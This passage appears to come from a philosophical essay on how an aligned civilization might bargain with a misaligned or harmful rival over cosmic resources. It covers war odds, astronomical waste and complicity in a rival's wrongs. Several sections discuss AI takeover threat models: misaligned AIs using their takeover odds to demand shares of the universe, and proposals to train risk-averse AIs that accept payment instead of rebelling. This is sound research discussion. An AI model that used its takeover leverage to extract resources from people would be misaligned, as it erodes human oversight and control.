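When *de* reaches 1, the range has no width, so no division of the resources is better than war for both sides. This happens if *d* and *e* are both 1, meaning each side considers the other's use of a unit as bad as its own use is good. It also happens if *d* is 9 and *e* is 1/9, meaning the rival dislikes the aligned side's use of a unit only a ninth as much as it likes its own.

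In Tomasik's SignFlip, *de* is always 1. If the aligned side maximizes V and the rival maximizes −V, the rival values a unit in its own hands at *d* and a unit in the aligned side's hands at −1. Dividing both by *d* gives 1 and −1/*d*, so *e* is 1/*d*. Any deal that is better than war for one side is worse than war for the other by the same amount, measured in V.

If *de* is greater than 1, both sides can do better than war by agreeing to leave some resources unused. Suppose *d* and *e* are both 2. If each side leaves one of its units empty, it loses 1 from its own unit and gains 2 because the other side's unit is empty too. By contrast, no treaty can benefit both sides if their goals are exactly opposite.

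A bargaining range doesn't determine which deal the two sides will reach. Tomasik suggests using John Nash's solution, which picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. In a variant of the wildlife example where the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, and under an assumed curve of possible deals, the ecologists get about 88 and the welfarists about 34, compared with the 80 and 20 they would expect from fighting. Tomasik admits that such bargains favour the powerful and sees no way around it.

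In the linear model, the Nash solution is the midpoint of the bargaining range. If the two sides have even odds of winning a conflict that would destroy a fifth of the resources, and the rival cares only about its own holdings, the aligned side keeps 0.50 of the resources when the rival's goals are worthless and 0.59 when they are harmful with *d* = 9. The harmful rival gets only 0.09 less than the worthless one, but the deal's value to the aligned side falls from 0.5 to −3.1.

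### Better than war, worse than nothing

A deal is worse than an empty universe if *s* − *d*(1 − *s*) is negative, which means the aligned side's share *s* is below *d*/(1 + *d*). If *d* is 9, the aligned side must keep at least 0.90 to reach that threshold. If the two sides have even odds of winning a war, the rival won't concede more than 0.60, so every deal that both sides prefer to war is worse than an empty universe. If the rival's goals are merely worthless, any share above zero is better than an empty universe.

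The difference is starker when the aligned side is weak. Suppose it has a 5% chance of winning, war would destroy a fifth of everything, and *d* is 9. War is then worth 0.8 × (0.05 − 9 × 0.95) = −6.8. The smallest acceptable share is 0.04 + 0.18 = 0.22, which is also worth −6.8. The rival will concede up to 0.24, so even the best deal is worth −6.6.

This deal is worse than emptiness for the aligned side, but refusing it would lead to war, which is worse still. The aligned side can't choose emptiness unless it can destroy the whole stock. At *d* = 9, it would need a chance of winning above 87.5% to get a deal better than both emptiness and war.

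At *d* = 9, a deal that gives the aligned side 0.22 is exactly as good for it as war, even though it has only a 5% chance of winning. The deal gives it 0.18 more than it could expect from war, but leaves the rival with 0.78 instead of an expected 0.76. The harm from that extra 0.02 cancels the aligned side's gain.

### How bad is a unit in the rival's hands?

The disvalue rate, *d*, depends partly on how much of the rival's territory it turns into something bad. For the indifferent AI in the earlier star example, *d* is about a billionth if misery and happiness count equally. Even if misery counted a million times as much, *d* would be only 0.001. With even odds of winning a conflict that destroys a fifth of the resources, that would raise the smallest acceptable share from 0.4 to 0.4002.

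If most of the ceded territory is bad, the loss depends on *d*, how bad the territory is per unit of resources compared with the good the aligned side would have made. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best experiences are far better than most others, and the worst far worse. The aligned side would presumably choose something close to the best. An AI that makes depressed minds by mistake isn't trying to make the worst, so its *d* might be well below 1 even if nearly every mind it makes is unhappy. A rival with reversed values would try to make the worst, so its *d* would depend on how the worst compares with the best.

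Forethought gives several reasons why bad things might outweigh good ones. On some moral views, suffering counts for more than the same amount of happiness. Some bad things may in fact take far fewer resources to make than any goods that would compensate for them. Or there may be a limit to how good a future can be, but no meaningful limit to how bad.

That last idea depends on how a view combines good and bad. Suppose there is a ceiling on value, and one future has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, while another has 5 of good and none of bad. If the view subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, the totals are 9 and 5, so the larger future is better. If it applies the ceiling to the good alone and counts the bad separately, the larger future may be worse. When 5 units of good already come close to the ceiling, the other 5 add little and may not make up for the 1 unit of bad.

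Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is more natural to count good and bad separately, because subtracting the bad from the good first has a strange consequence. If a million galaxies of bad cancelled a million galaxies of good, adding one flourishing solar system could make the whole future close to the best possible. But counting separately makes a view extremely sensitive to harm. On a view that treats good and bad symmetrically and lets one flourishing solar system get more than halfway to the ceiling on value, a civilization across every reachable star would lose more than half its possible value if a single star system's worth of it were bad.

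It is hard to see where a limit on badness would come from, since doubling the size of a terrible future could always make it twice as bad. A limit would also have odd results. Adding enormous amounts of suffering to a world already near the limit would make almost no difference, so a view that counts good and bad separately could recommend doing this for the sake of a small good. Forethought's collected *Better Futures* essays include an argument against the opposite asymmetry, in which good has a much higher limit than bad. If you started with an empty world and kept adding a mixture of many bad things and a few good ones, the world would get worse until it reached the limit on badness, and then it would start to get better.

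If the aligned side's view has a ceiling, *d* isn't fixed. The aligned side's first few star systems might be worth a great deal to it and later ones almost nothing, while each unit the rival controls does the same harm. Such an aligned side needs few resources to be satisfied, and after that its effective *d* is very large.

In an illustrative table, Moorhouse and MacAskill score the best feasible future at 1 and extinction at 0. The worst feasible future scores −1 if value has no limits, and −10,000 if there is a limit on how good a future can be but not on how bad. A rival that made its territory as bad as possible would have a *d* of about 1 on the first scoring and 10,000 on the second. With even odds of winning a war, raising *d* from 9 to 10,000 raises the smallest acceptable share only from 0.58 to just under 0.60, but lowers the value of war from −3.2 to about −4,000. If no amount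 of happiness can make up for torture, *d* is effectively infinite and the aligned side should demand 0.60, which is also the most the rival will concede, so neither side gains from a deal.

### Odds and promises

These figures all assume that both sides know the odds. In Fearon's $100 example, if each person is certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no split can give them both that much. Rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so Fearon attributes disagreement to private information, such as military secrets. Sharing that information would reveal a deal that both sides prefer to war, but each side gains by exaggerating its strength or resolve, so neither can take the other at its word. The Germans in 1914 could have asked Britain and Russia whether they would fight, but they had no reason to trust the answer.

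Disagreement about who would win a fight is much more dangerous when the rival is harmful. Suppose a fight would destroy a fifth of the resources, and the aligned side puts its own chance of winning at 55% while the rival puts it at 50%. If the rival is worthless, the aligned side demands at least 0.44 of the resources and the rival will concede up to 0.60, so they can still make a deal. If the rival is harmful, with *d* at 9, the aligned side demands at least 0.62, and they fight. A deal is possible with the worthless rival as long as the two estimates differ by no more than 25 percentage points, but with the harmful one the limit is 2.5. The aligned side also has a reason to exaggerate *d*, since the rival would have to offer more if it believed the exaggeration.

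The odds can also change over time. Tomasik compares a growing movement to a startup whose founders must decide whether to sell. Groupon turned down a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010, and by 2012 it was worth less than that. An aligned side that expects to grow stronger may be right to wait, but it may also be wrong about its prospects.

The model also assumes that both sides keep their promises. Suppose the rival intends to keep a treaty, but the aligned side thinks there is a 10% chance that the rival will break it and seize everything. The aligned side must then divide its smallest acceptable share by 0.9. Against a worthless rival, that share rises from 0.40 to 0.44, which still allows a deal. At *d* = 9, it rises from 0.58 to 0.64. The rival won't concede more than 0.60, so the two sides go to war because the rival can't prove its honesty.

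Forethought thinks superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible, but distance would still be a problem. Tomasik imagines a congress for the Virgo Supercluster, which is 110 million light-years across. Delegates from the most distant galaxies would take 55 million years to reach the centre, and their decisions would take as long to get back. A galaxy that had broken the treaty could also destroy the inspectors. Tomasik suggests that every galaxy could contain factions that keep one another in check. Alternatively, the parties could agree on the division before anyone sends out colonizing probes, though their descendants might not keep the same goals for billions of years.

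### Appetite for risk

In the model, half of everything for certain is worth as much as an even chance of everything. Tomasik describes an agent that would prefer the gamble because it thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. To this agent, a single brain made from all the matter in reach, *M*, would be worth *M*². An even chance of that brain is worth *M*²/2, while half of the matter for certain is worth *M*²/4. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

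Suppose the rival's utility were the square of its share of resources, and war gave each side even odds of winning but destroyed a fifth of the resources. The rival would value war at 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32, so it would want about 0.57 of the resources for certain. Against a rival whose goals are merely worthless, the aligned side needs at least 0.40. The two demands total about 0.97, so there is just enough for both. If each unit the rival holds does as much harm as a unit held by the aligned side does good (*d* = 1), the aligned side needs at least 0.50, and the total of about 1.07 is more than there is to divide.

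The two sides could hold a lottery instead, as Fearon says Mafia families have apparently done to allocate construction contracts. The rival would accept any lottery that gave it at least a 32% chance of everything. Even at *d* = 9, the aligned side would accept any that gave it at least a 58% chance. Both would therefore prefer a lottery to a war if the aligned side's chance of winning the lottery were between 58% and 68%.

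An agent with diminishing returns is much easier to bargain with. Tomasik gives the example of an egoist who wants only one immortal copy of herself. She has little use for the rest of the universe, so she would give up a small chance of winning all of it for a near-certainty of the tiny part she needs. Only one side has to be like this for both to gain, just as insurance benefits both customers who fear a loss and insurers who can easily afford it.

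Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to be risk-averse about resources. A risk-neutral AI with an even chance of taking over the universe would cooperate only if offered more than half of it. Suppose instead that an AI with the same chance of takeover gets utility 1 − e^(−0.01*w*) from wealth worth *w* dollars, which can never exceed 1. For this AI, $394 is worth about 98% as much as the universe, so it would cooperate for an offer of $394 if it thought there was a 51% chance that humans would pay. Paid as a continuing wage, this comes to about 10 cents a day.

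If a harmful rival were this risk-averse, its degree of harmfulness would hardly matter. At *d* = 10,000, giving it $394 of resources would be about as bad as losing $4 million, which is trivial compared with a war over galaxies.

The AI must also think that payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. An AI with a 95% chance of winning would settle for about $457 if it were 96% sure of payment, but no amount would be enough if it were only 94% sure. Forethought accepts that the method would fail with an AI that is nearly certain to win, and hopes to make deals with earlier, weaker ones. A rival might still be uncertain enough if neither it nor the aligned side could easily defeat the other. But an error that reversed its goal could also reverse its attitude to risk. If V made an AI prefer a safe outcome to a gamble with the same average, −V would make it prefer the gamble.

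## Ceding to a worthless rival as waste

A galaxy of paperclips has nothing bad in it, but the aligned side could have filled the same galaxy with people living good lives. Economists call this loss an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of a resource. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives a well-known estimate of how much humanity might lose this way.

Bostrom was writing about delay in settling space, while stars use up energy that could have supported living beings. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars. A computer around one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷, which gives the 10²⁵ minds per star mentioned earlier. On those figures, each century of delay loses about 10³⁸ potential lives, or 10²⁹ per second. If people need biological bodies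 and each star supports only 10¹⁰ of them, the loss is still more than 10¹³ lives per second.

According to the EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, writers now mostly use the term for expansion that fails or goes wrong. Ceding a galaxy to a paperclip maximizer would be waste in that sense. Bostrom's figures imply that a galaxy of 100 billion stars could hold 10²¹ biological people at a time, or 10³⁶ simulated ones.

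Ceding a galaxy may lose it permanently, unlike a delay in settling it. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom calculates that cutting the risk of never settling space by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, giving up 1% of everything forever loses as much value as postponing all settlement by about 10 million years. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If galaxies are useful for a billion years, giving up one loses about as much value as an 18-day postponement.

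Bostrom concluded that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should care far more about safety than speed. Similar reasoning favours some concessions. If ceding 1% of the galaxies lowers the chance of losing all of them by more than one percentage point, the aligned side should expect more good lives with the concession.

### Waste compared with what?

Every ceded galaxy is a loss compared with total control, but an aligned side with total control would have no reason to bargain. *Agenda*, a proposal for making deals with partially misaligned AIs, gives the example of an AI that is only slightly superhuman. It thinks it has a 20% chance of taking over the world and a further 10% chance of destroying it by accident. It offers not to try if humans give it a quarter of everything.

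If humans refuse the deal and the AI tries to take over, humans have a 70% chance of keeping everything, so they hold 70% of the universe on average. Under the deal they hold 75%. The AI also gains, because it gets 25% instead of an average of 20%. Both gains come from the 10% that a fight would destroy on average. The deal wastes a quarter of the universe compared with total human control, but a fight would waste an average of 30%, which would go to the AI or to nobody.

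In a much more lopsided example from the same proposal, an AI that is 99.9% sure it can take over offers to leave humans 0.05% of the reachable universe if they don't resist. Compared with total human control, the deal wastes nearly everything, but the proposal recommends it as vastly better than a fight that humans would almost certainly lose.

The recommendation depends on what happens if the AI fails. If humans would then always end up with everything, fighting gives them a 0.1% chance of the whole universe. That is worth 0.1% of the universe on average, twice the 0.05% the AI is offering, so under the rule for the smallest acceptable share they should refuse. But the AI might also fail by destroying the world. If more than half of its failures would end that way, fighting is worth less than 0.05% and humans should accept.

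Most people would probably take the deal without doing this calculation. It leaves them about 10 million galaxies, and few would accept almost certain death for a tiny chance of having 20 billion. But that judgment assumes that 20 billion galaxies are less than 2,000 times as good as 10 million, which is false on some moral views.

Losing 99.95% of the universe would be a disaster whatever humans decide. The proposal attributes this loss to the weak position humans were already in, since most of it has happened by the time the AI makes its offer, and the deal saves part of what is left.

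This is reasonable for a single deal, but it could excuse a long series of them. Suppose humans build ten misaligned AIs, and each demands a quarter of whatever remains. Each deal might be better than a fight, but after ten of them humans would have less than 6% of the universe. The proposal's answer is that people who keep building misaligned AIs deserve that outcome. A better answer is that they should have used a different baseline for each of two decisions, comparing an AI's offer with fighting, and the likely result of building another AI with what they would keep if they didn't build it.

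### What the lost galaxies were worth

On a linear view, twice the resources can produce twice the value, so ceding half of the universe loses half of the value. An ideal civilization that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible one. On a linear view, an aligned side that cedes more than half of everything can't reach that level.

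Bostrom points out that the argument also works for non-utilitarians who value friendship, noble character or beauty, as long as they think more of these things is always better and don't value the future less because it is far away. A view that gives some weight to diversity, which may matter less as a population grows, leads to a similar conclusion if another important component of value keeps growing with scale.

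On a linear view, how well the aligned side uses its share can matter as much as how much it keeps. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses of resources are probably far better than most others. If the best use is ten times as good as an ordinary one, an aligned side that kept a tenth of the universe and put it to the best use would do as well as one that kept everything and put it to ordinary use. An aligned side could therefore waste more by settling its own galaxies carelessly than by ceding some to a rival.

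Even a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of wellbeing, might not mind losing the reachable universe very much. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* describes an argument that such a person should have agreed to trade influence in this universe for influence in others with far more resources, and so should act as if the trade had happened. The argument depends on making sense of a bargain that nobody struck, and the post notes that a total utilitarian may reject it.

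Other people would be satisfied with much less than a universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives, on Earth or beyond it, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. In their illustrative scoring, this future achieves 0.8 of the best feasible value on a view that puts a low ceiling on value, and 0.0001 on a view without a ceiling. Suppose a rival offers the aligned side our solar system in exchange for everything else. This is a very good deal on the first view. On a linear view, the aligned side should fight instead, even with only a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning everything, because that chance is worth 200,000 galaxies on average. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that preferences like this can seem fanatical.

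The following table compares a linear view with a satiable view that a single galaxy would satisfy completely. On both views, the best possible outcome scores 1 and the rival's paperclips score 0.

| Outcome for the aligned side | Linear view | Satiable view |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the universe | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.05% of the universe | 0.0005 | 1 |
| One galaxy | one 20-billionth | 1 |
| A 0.1% chance of the whole universe | 0.001 | 0.001 |

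In the example of the nearly invincible AI, the offer is a thousand times as good as fighting under the satiable view but half as good under the linear view, assuming the AI's failures never destroy the world.

Both kinds of people might belong to the same aligned side. Forethought suggests they could divide their territory, with the Milky Way going to those who want a common-sense utopia and every other galaxy to total utilitarians. If the aligned side then had to cede half of the universe to a rival, the first group could keep its galaxy, and the total utilitarians would bear nearly the entire loss. It would be unfair to let the first group negotiate the treaty alone.

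People may also change their minds as they get richer. Someone with little money may want a comfortable life much more than a distant galaxy. Once she is extremely rich, she may care mostly about whatever she can never have enough of. Forethought's examples include owning galaxies as collector's items and having more and more shrines to oneself. If she agreed while poor to cede nearly everything, she might regret it later.

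Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that many plausible views are satiable. The most natural way to limit value is to put a ceiling on the value of the whole universe, which probably contains many alien civilizations beyond our reach. Whatever humans do would then change the total only slightly, and over such a small change the value gained is almost proportional to the resources used. People who hold this view should treat ceding half of the reachable galaxies as losing about half of the value they could have added. A satiable view has to put its ceiling on the difference humanity makes, ignoring the aliens. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such views have serious problems. For example, they can lead someone to prefer one gamble to another that offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of overall value.

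On a satiable view, what a paperclip maximizer does while making paperclips might also be objectionable. Suppose the aligned side cedes half of the universe and the rival uses a billionth of that half to run miserable workers. If each galaxy has 100 billion stars, that would be about a trillion star systems' worth of misery. As noted earlier, a single star system's worth can remove more than half of the possible value on a satiable view that counts good and bad separately. A trillion could cancel nearly everything the aligned side had built, so on that view this rival is harmful rather than worthless.

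Someone unsure which view is right could average the scores each view gives an outcome. If she gives equal weight to one linear view and two satiable ones, the common-sense utopia scores about 0.53. She should then accept the solar system from a worthless rival unless the aligned side has a better than 53% chance of winning everything. But Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this method, because fixing the best feasible future at 1 makes each galaxy count for less the more galaxies there are. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the universe within reach was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Anyone using this method would have had to cut the linear view's weight in her decisions to less than a billionth of what it had been, because there was more to gain. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is more plausible that the linear view should count for more than the satiable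 ones, at least in choices between outcomes that are all better than extinction. If they are right, people who are unsure should regard large concessions to a worthless rival as a great loss.

### When paperclips are the better outcome

The loss can even become a gain for people who care mainly about suffering. Someone who cares about nothing else would value a galaxy of paperclips at zero and any galaxy containing suffering below zero. The aligned side's galaxies might well contain some. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that future decision-makers might tolerate some suffering out of respect for people's autonomy, or treat digital beings as property. If one in a million people in a galaxy of 10²¹ people were miserable, that would be 10¹⁵ people, more than 100,000 times the number alive today. Ceding the galaxy to a paperclip maximizer would prevent that misery.

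A less extreme view might count a miserable life as 100 times as bad as a good life is good. On that view, a galaxy does more harm than good if more than about 1% of the lives in it are miserable. Forethought uses the same weighting to argue that if groups within a civilization spent 1% of all resources carrying out the worst threats against one another, the whole future would be worse than extinction.

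These people could still prefer that the aligned side kept the galaxy. The aligned side may be able to run it without any suffering, and the rival may use workers that suffer. Nobody knows which side would cause more suffering there. If the aligned side is willing to listen, these people would probably do better to bargain with it over how it treats the beings in its territory than to hope that a paperclip maximizer uses machinery that doesn't suffer.

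### Whether waste is a moral failing

If a paperclip maximizer gets the galaxy, the people who might have lived there will never exist, so it is hard to see whom the aligned side has wronged. Forethought points out that people who don't exist can't complain. Bostrom considers a "person-affecting" version of utilitarianism, on which we have obligations mainly to people who already exist or will exist. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts short existing people's lives, and the lives that never begin aren't a further loss. Choices that shape the distant future also affect which sperm fertilizes which egg, so they usually change who is born instead of making the same people better or worse off.

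People alive today could still lose something. Dividing 20 billion galaxies among 8 billion people would give each of them two and a half. Bostrom notes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with much less money, but he also thinks advanced technology might turn resources into much longer lives and greater mental powers, and it isn't clear that the benefits would run out. If current people live long enough to use their galaxies, ceding half of them could be a serious loss even on a person-affecting view.

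However, the same view gives them a strong reason to make peace, since they can benefit only if they survive. If they accept 0.05% of the universe from the nearly invincible AI, everyone alive survives, with one galaxy for every 800 people, whereas if they fight, they will almost certainly die. They should also want to settle quickly, because anyone who dies of old age during a long stand-off gets nothing from the treaty.

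Non-utilitarians might distinguish between making the world worse and wronging someone. A couple who decide not to have a child may leave the world with one less happy person, but they haven't wronged the child. Likewise, a galaxy of paperclips can be an enormous loss without a victim. But if the rival's territory were full of suffering minds, those minds would exist and have every reason to complain.

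Waste can still be a moral failing when the aligned side could easily have avoided it. The aligned side acts on behalf of people whose values favour using the galaxies well. If it gives the rival a million galaxies more than the rival would have settled for, it fails those people, much as a trustee fails a client by giving the client's money to a harmless eccentric. Forethought warns against relying on complaints to find out what matters, since past moral progress often depended on mistreated groups speaking up for themselves, which chickens can't do. The comparison is limited, because chickens on factory farms suffer and people who never exist don't.

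The reasoning above gives the rival's goals no moral weight of their own, which Carlsmith questions. He thinks that being nice means giving some weight to what other agents want, simply because they want it. If someone woke up in a civilization of peaceful paperclip makers with no suffering in it, he thinks they should probably leave it mostly alone, even if they could take over and make something better. He also thinks humans should help agents with strange values on those agents' own terms when doing so takes few resources, and he is open to including AIs that aren't conscious. If he is right, a ceded galaxy isn't entirely wasted, because the rival gets something it wants.

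But the aligned side can give the rival's wishes some weight without giving them much. Carlsmith denies that satisfying preferences is all that matters, partly because of what that view would imply about paperclip maximizers. If satisfying the rival were worth 1% as much as filling the same galaxy with good lives, ceding the galaxy would still lose 99% of its value. He also points out that peace and respect for property don't guarantee a future with any love, joy or even consciousness, so agents who care about those things need enough power to preserve them. His argument gives the aligned side a reason to leave the rival's paperclips alone, and perhaps to grant a peaceful paperclip maximizer a few galaxies even if it could be defeated easily, but it doesn't justify ceding half of the universe to one that the aligned side has no need to appease.

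## Ceding to a harmful rival as complicity

If the aligned side cedes a galaxy to a rival that fills it with suffering, the victims have a complaint against the rival, and perhaps against the aligned side too. Aid workers face a similar problem when they can reach people in need only by dealing with the people who abuse them. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and Robert Goodin, a philosopher, try to work out how much blame such helpers deserve. Their book begins with a soldier who asked Lepora, after a medical talk in a war-torn country, whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes, because a rape that also causes an infection or an unwanted pregnancy is worse, but she wondered whether her answer had made her complicit.

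### Contributors and co-principals

Lepora and Goodin use "complicity" only for contributing to a wrong that somebody else commits. Someone whose own action is part of the wrong is a co-principal and bears full responsibility for it. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a reader's summary of their book, gives the example of a bank robbery, in which the lookout and the getaway driver are co-principals along with the people holding the guns. A person can also be associated with a wrong without affecting it. Lepora and Goodin suggest in *On complicity and compromise: a précis* that pardoning a wrong that is wholly in the past may be an example.

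Someone can be complicit in a wrong without wanting it to happen. Lepora and Goodin require only that the accomplice contributes voluntarily and knows, or could and should have known, that they are contributing and that the other person's act is wrong. In their example, a wife pays a doctor a huge sum to prescribe drugs, which she uses to drug her husband so that she can meet her lover. The doctor would be delighted if she lost the prescription on the way home and had to buy another, but he is still complicit. By the same standard, an aligned side that knowingly hands a galaxy to a torturer is complicit in the torture, however much it hates torture, provided that handing over the galaxy makes a difference.

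A treaty can make the aligned side responsible in two ways. Lepora and Goodin treat the parties to a compromise as co-principals in the agreement, so each shares responsibility for its existence. When the parties carry it out, each may also contribute to acts by the other that it considers wrong. A division of territory would be what Lepora and Goodin call a conjunction compromise, in which each party pursues some of its own principles and lets the other pursue some opposite ones. Each then enables the other's wrongdoing. Lepora and Goodin think this multiplies responsibility instead of diluting it, since each party answers for its own acts and for its part in the other's.

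The terms could also make the aligned side more than a contributor to the rival's wrongs. If it agreed to run the rival's torture programs on its own computers, it would be a co-principal in the torture, and its position would be closer to that of Bernard Williams's Jim, who can save nineteen prisoners only by shooting a twentieth himself. A promise never to interfere in the rival's territory is less extreme, but Lepora and Goodin hold that people who agree not to do something they ought to do are directly responsible for the omission. If the aligned side would otherwise have a duty to rescue the rival's victims, signing such a promise is a wrong of its own as well as a contribution to the rival's.

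### The measure of blame

In Lepora and Goodin's account, blame for complicity depends on four things: how bad the wrong is, whether the accomplice is responsible for contributing to it, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purposes. The reader's summary gives the formula as

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP),

where CB is the accomplice's blameworthiness, RF her responsibility, BF the badness of the wrong, CF her contribution and SP the shared purpose. Responsibility multiplies both terms, so someone who isn't responsible bears no blame. Someone who shares none of the wrongdoer's purposes can still be to blame through the first term.

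The badness factor measures how bad the wrong is, not how much blame the wrongdoer deserves. Suppose a man shoots a woman dead because someone has threatened to kill his wife unless he does. Killing the woman is worse than making the threat, but the person who made the threat is more to blame, because the killer acted under duress. If a cosmic ray has reversed a rival's goals, the rival might not be blameworthy at all, but that wouldn't make what it does less bad or excuse the aligned side for helping.

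The rival might be no more capable of wrongdoing than a flood is. The aligned side would then have no wrongdoer to be complicit with, but that would hardly help its case, since someone who knowingly opens a dam above a village is responsible for drowning the people there. The rest of this section assumes that a superintelligence that tortures minds wrongs them.

If the rival only makes paperclips and harms nobody, BF is zero. SP is also zero because there is no wrongful purpose for the aligned side to share, so the formula assigns no blame for complicity, though the aligned side may still have wasted a galaxy. If the rival fills its territory with torment, BF is enormous, and the aligned side's blame depends on its responsibility and contribution.

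This makes the contrast between waste and complicity more exact, and it shows why the rival's goals alone don't settle which one a concession is. BF is the badness of the wrong that the concession assists, and the rival may commit that wrong while pursuing a neutral goal. If a paperclip maximizer uses the resources it is ceded to conquer an alien civilization and kill everyone in it, an aligned side that could have foreseen this is complicit in the killing.

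The same applies to suffering workers. In the earlier example, a paperclip maximizer's 10¹⁶ miserable minds around one star were negligible beside the 10²⁵ happy ones the aligned side could have put there, but the formula doesn't weigh the harm against the lost happiness. Giving this rival a galaxy of 100 billion such stars would produce 10²⁷ miserable minds, a hundred times as many as giving a single star to a rival that filled it entirely with misery. If the lives are equally bad, the aligned side could be more complicit with the paperclip maximizer.

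A goal can also be harmful by some human standards without wronging anybody. Someone who values untouched space could consider a galaxy of paperclips a terrible loss, even though it has no victims. To call the concession complicity, she would also have to argue that the aligned side was contributing to a wrong.

The information the aligned side shares matters as well. *The Tortured Patient* (Lepora and Millum 2011) compares two psychologists who examine a prisoner and write reports that his torturers will read. One records that he has an anxiety disorder, and the other that he is terrified of spiders. The torturers can use the second report to decide what to do to him. Likewise, a detailed account of human psychology might help a spiteful rival more than several galaxies would, because the rival could make much worse things with the matter it already had.

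### Would the rival have taken it anyway?

An aligned side accused of complicity might answer that the rival would have seized the galaxy anyway. Lepora and Goodin accept this answer only if it is true in every realistic course of events. They call a contribution definitely essential if the wrong couldn't happen without it, and potentially essential if the wrong depends on it in some possible courses of events but not in others. If four marksmen in a firing squad hit the victim's heart at the same moment, no single shot makes the difference. But if three of the rifles had jammed, the victim's death would have depended on the fourth. Each marksman's contribution is therefore potentially essential, and so is that of a back-up assassin who never has to fire.

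They judge a contribution by what the contributor could reasonably expect when she acted, since morality is supposed to guide choices before anyone knows how they will turn out. They also measure how central the contribution is by listing the ways the wrong might happen, weighting each by its probability, and finding the weighted share of them in which the contribution is necessary.

The bargaining model from earlier gives a rough estimate of how often ceding a region changes what happens there. If each side is equally likely to win and a war would destroy a fifth of everything, the rival would hold any given region after a war 40% of the time. In the other 60% of cases, the aligned side would hold the region or the war would have destroyed it, so ceding it changes the outcome. The following table repeats the calculation for other odds, at a disvalue rate *d* of 9. The share ceded is the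 rival's share under a deal halfway along the bargaining range.

| Aligned side's chance of winning | Share ceded | Chance that ceding a region makes the difference | Resources the rival holds only because of the cession, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 96% | 0.048 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 60% | 0.246 |
| 5% | 0.77 | 24% | 0.185 |

A strong aligned side cedes very little, but its decision to cede a region greatly affects what happens there. A weak one cedes most of the universe, though the rival would probably have taken most of it anyway. Even an aligned side with no chance of winning makes some difference in this model, because a war would have destroyed a fifth of the resources.

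A deal also keeps resources away from the rival. At even odds, the aligned side keeps 0.59, and the rival would have held 40% of that after a war, which comes to 0.236. Subtracting this from 0.246 shows that the deal gives the rival only 0.01 more than it could have expected from fighting. The aligned side has contributed to a vast amount of harm if one uses 0.246, but a small amount if one uses 0.01. The larger figure includes all the minds that will suffer because of the treaty, and the smaller one subtracts the other minds that would have suffered because of a war. Lepora and Goodin's formula uses the larger figure, and the benefits are considered afterward, in judging whether the complicity was justified.

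A contribution's grade also depends on other features, such as its proximity to the wrong. A contribution is less proximate if more chances and choices stand between it and the wrong. If a rival's goal is to create suffering, hardly anything stands between the treaty and the torture except the time needed to build. A vengeful rival that would make paperclips unless provoked still has a choice to make, so ceding a galaxy to it is a more remote contribution. Physical distance doesn't affect proximity in this theory, so it makes no moral difference that the galaxy is millions of light-years away.

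Irreversibility increases the grade of complicity, because an act that can't be undone may lock in everything that follows. A permanent cession is worse than one the aligned side could revoke if it found suffering there. But the rival would want compensation for the risk of revocation. At even odds, a 10% chance of having its whole territory taken back would raise the smallest share it accepts from 0.40 to about 0.44. A revocable cession would therefore make the aligned side less complicit in what happened on each ceded planet, but it would have to cede more planets.

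Lepora and Goodin also mention frequency in their précis. A treaty that cedes territory once differs from one that sets up continuing trade, such as the earlier swap of iron-rich planets for stars. If the aligned side kept supplying the rival, each shipment would be another contribution. Its silence might also contribute, since Lepora and Goodin point out that condoning a wrong after it happens can help sustain a practice that produces more of them.

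How a treaty works can matter more than how much it cedes. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, more than two million people fled to neighbouring countries, where the forces that had carried out the genocide took control of the refugee camps. They diverted aid and used the refugees as human shields. In Lepora and Goodin's assessment, setting up the camps without separating the militias from the civilians was definitely essential to the abuse, while providing food and water afterward was at most potentially essential. The United Nations refugee agency hired 300 people to improve security but let the camp leader choose them. It also let militia leaders draw up the lists of people entitled to food. An aligned side that relied on its rival's reports about conditions in the rival's territory would make the same mistake.

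### A superintelligence at gunpoint

A bank teller who opens the vault because a robber is pointing a gun at him contributes to the robbery and knows it. On Lepora and Goodin's account he is complicit but not to blame, because he didn't act voluntarily. His responsibility factor is zero, so his blame is zero however much money the robber takes.

An aligned side facing a rival might claim the same excuse. Whether the excuse holds depends on what the side stood to lose by refusing and what refusing could have achieved. The rival might answer that the aligned side could have fought, but that isn't enough to defeat the excuse, because the teller could have fought too. Lepora and Goodin apply a similar test to the Rwandan refugees who, by staying in the camps, served as human shields for the militias. They would be reluctant to blame refugees who would almost certainly have died if they had risen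 up, and much more inclined to blame any who could easily have walked away.

Lepora and Millum discuss doctors whom a regime orders to assist with torture. They mention an Iraqi doctor who refused and was executed. Many people would regard his refusal as noble but beyond the call of duty. Lepora and Millum think a credible threat to a doctor's life can excuse complicity in something she can't prevent, but that lesser pressure doesn't, since doctors should accept moderate risks to act rightly.

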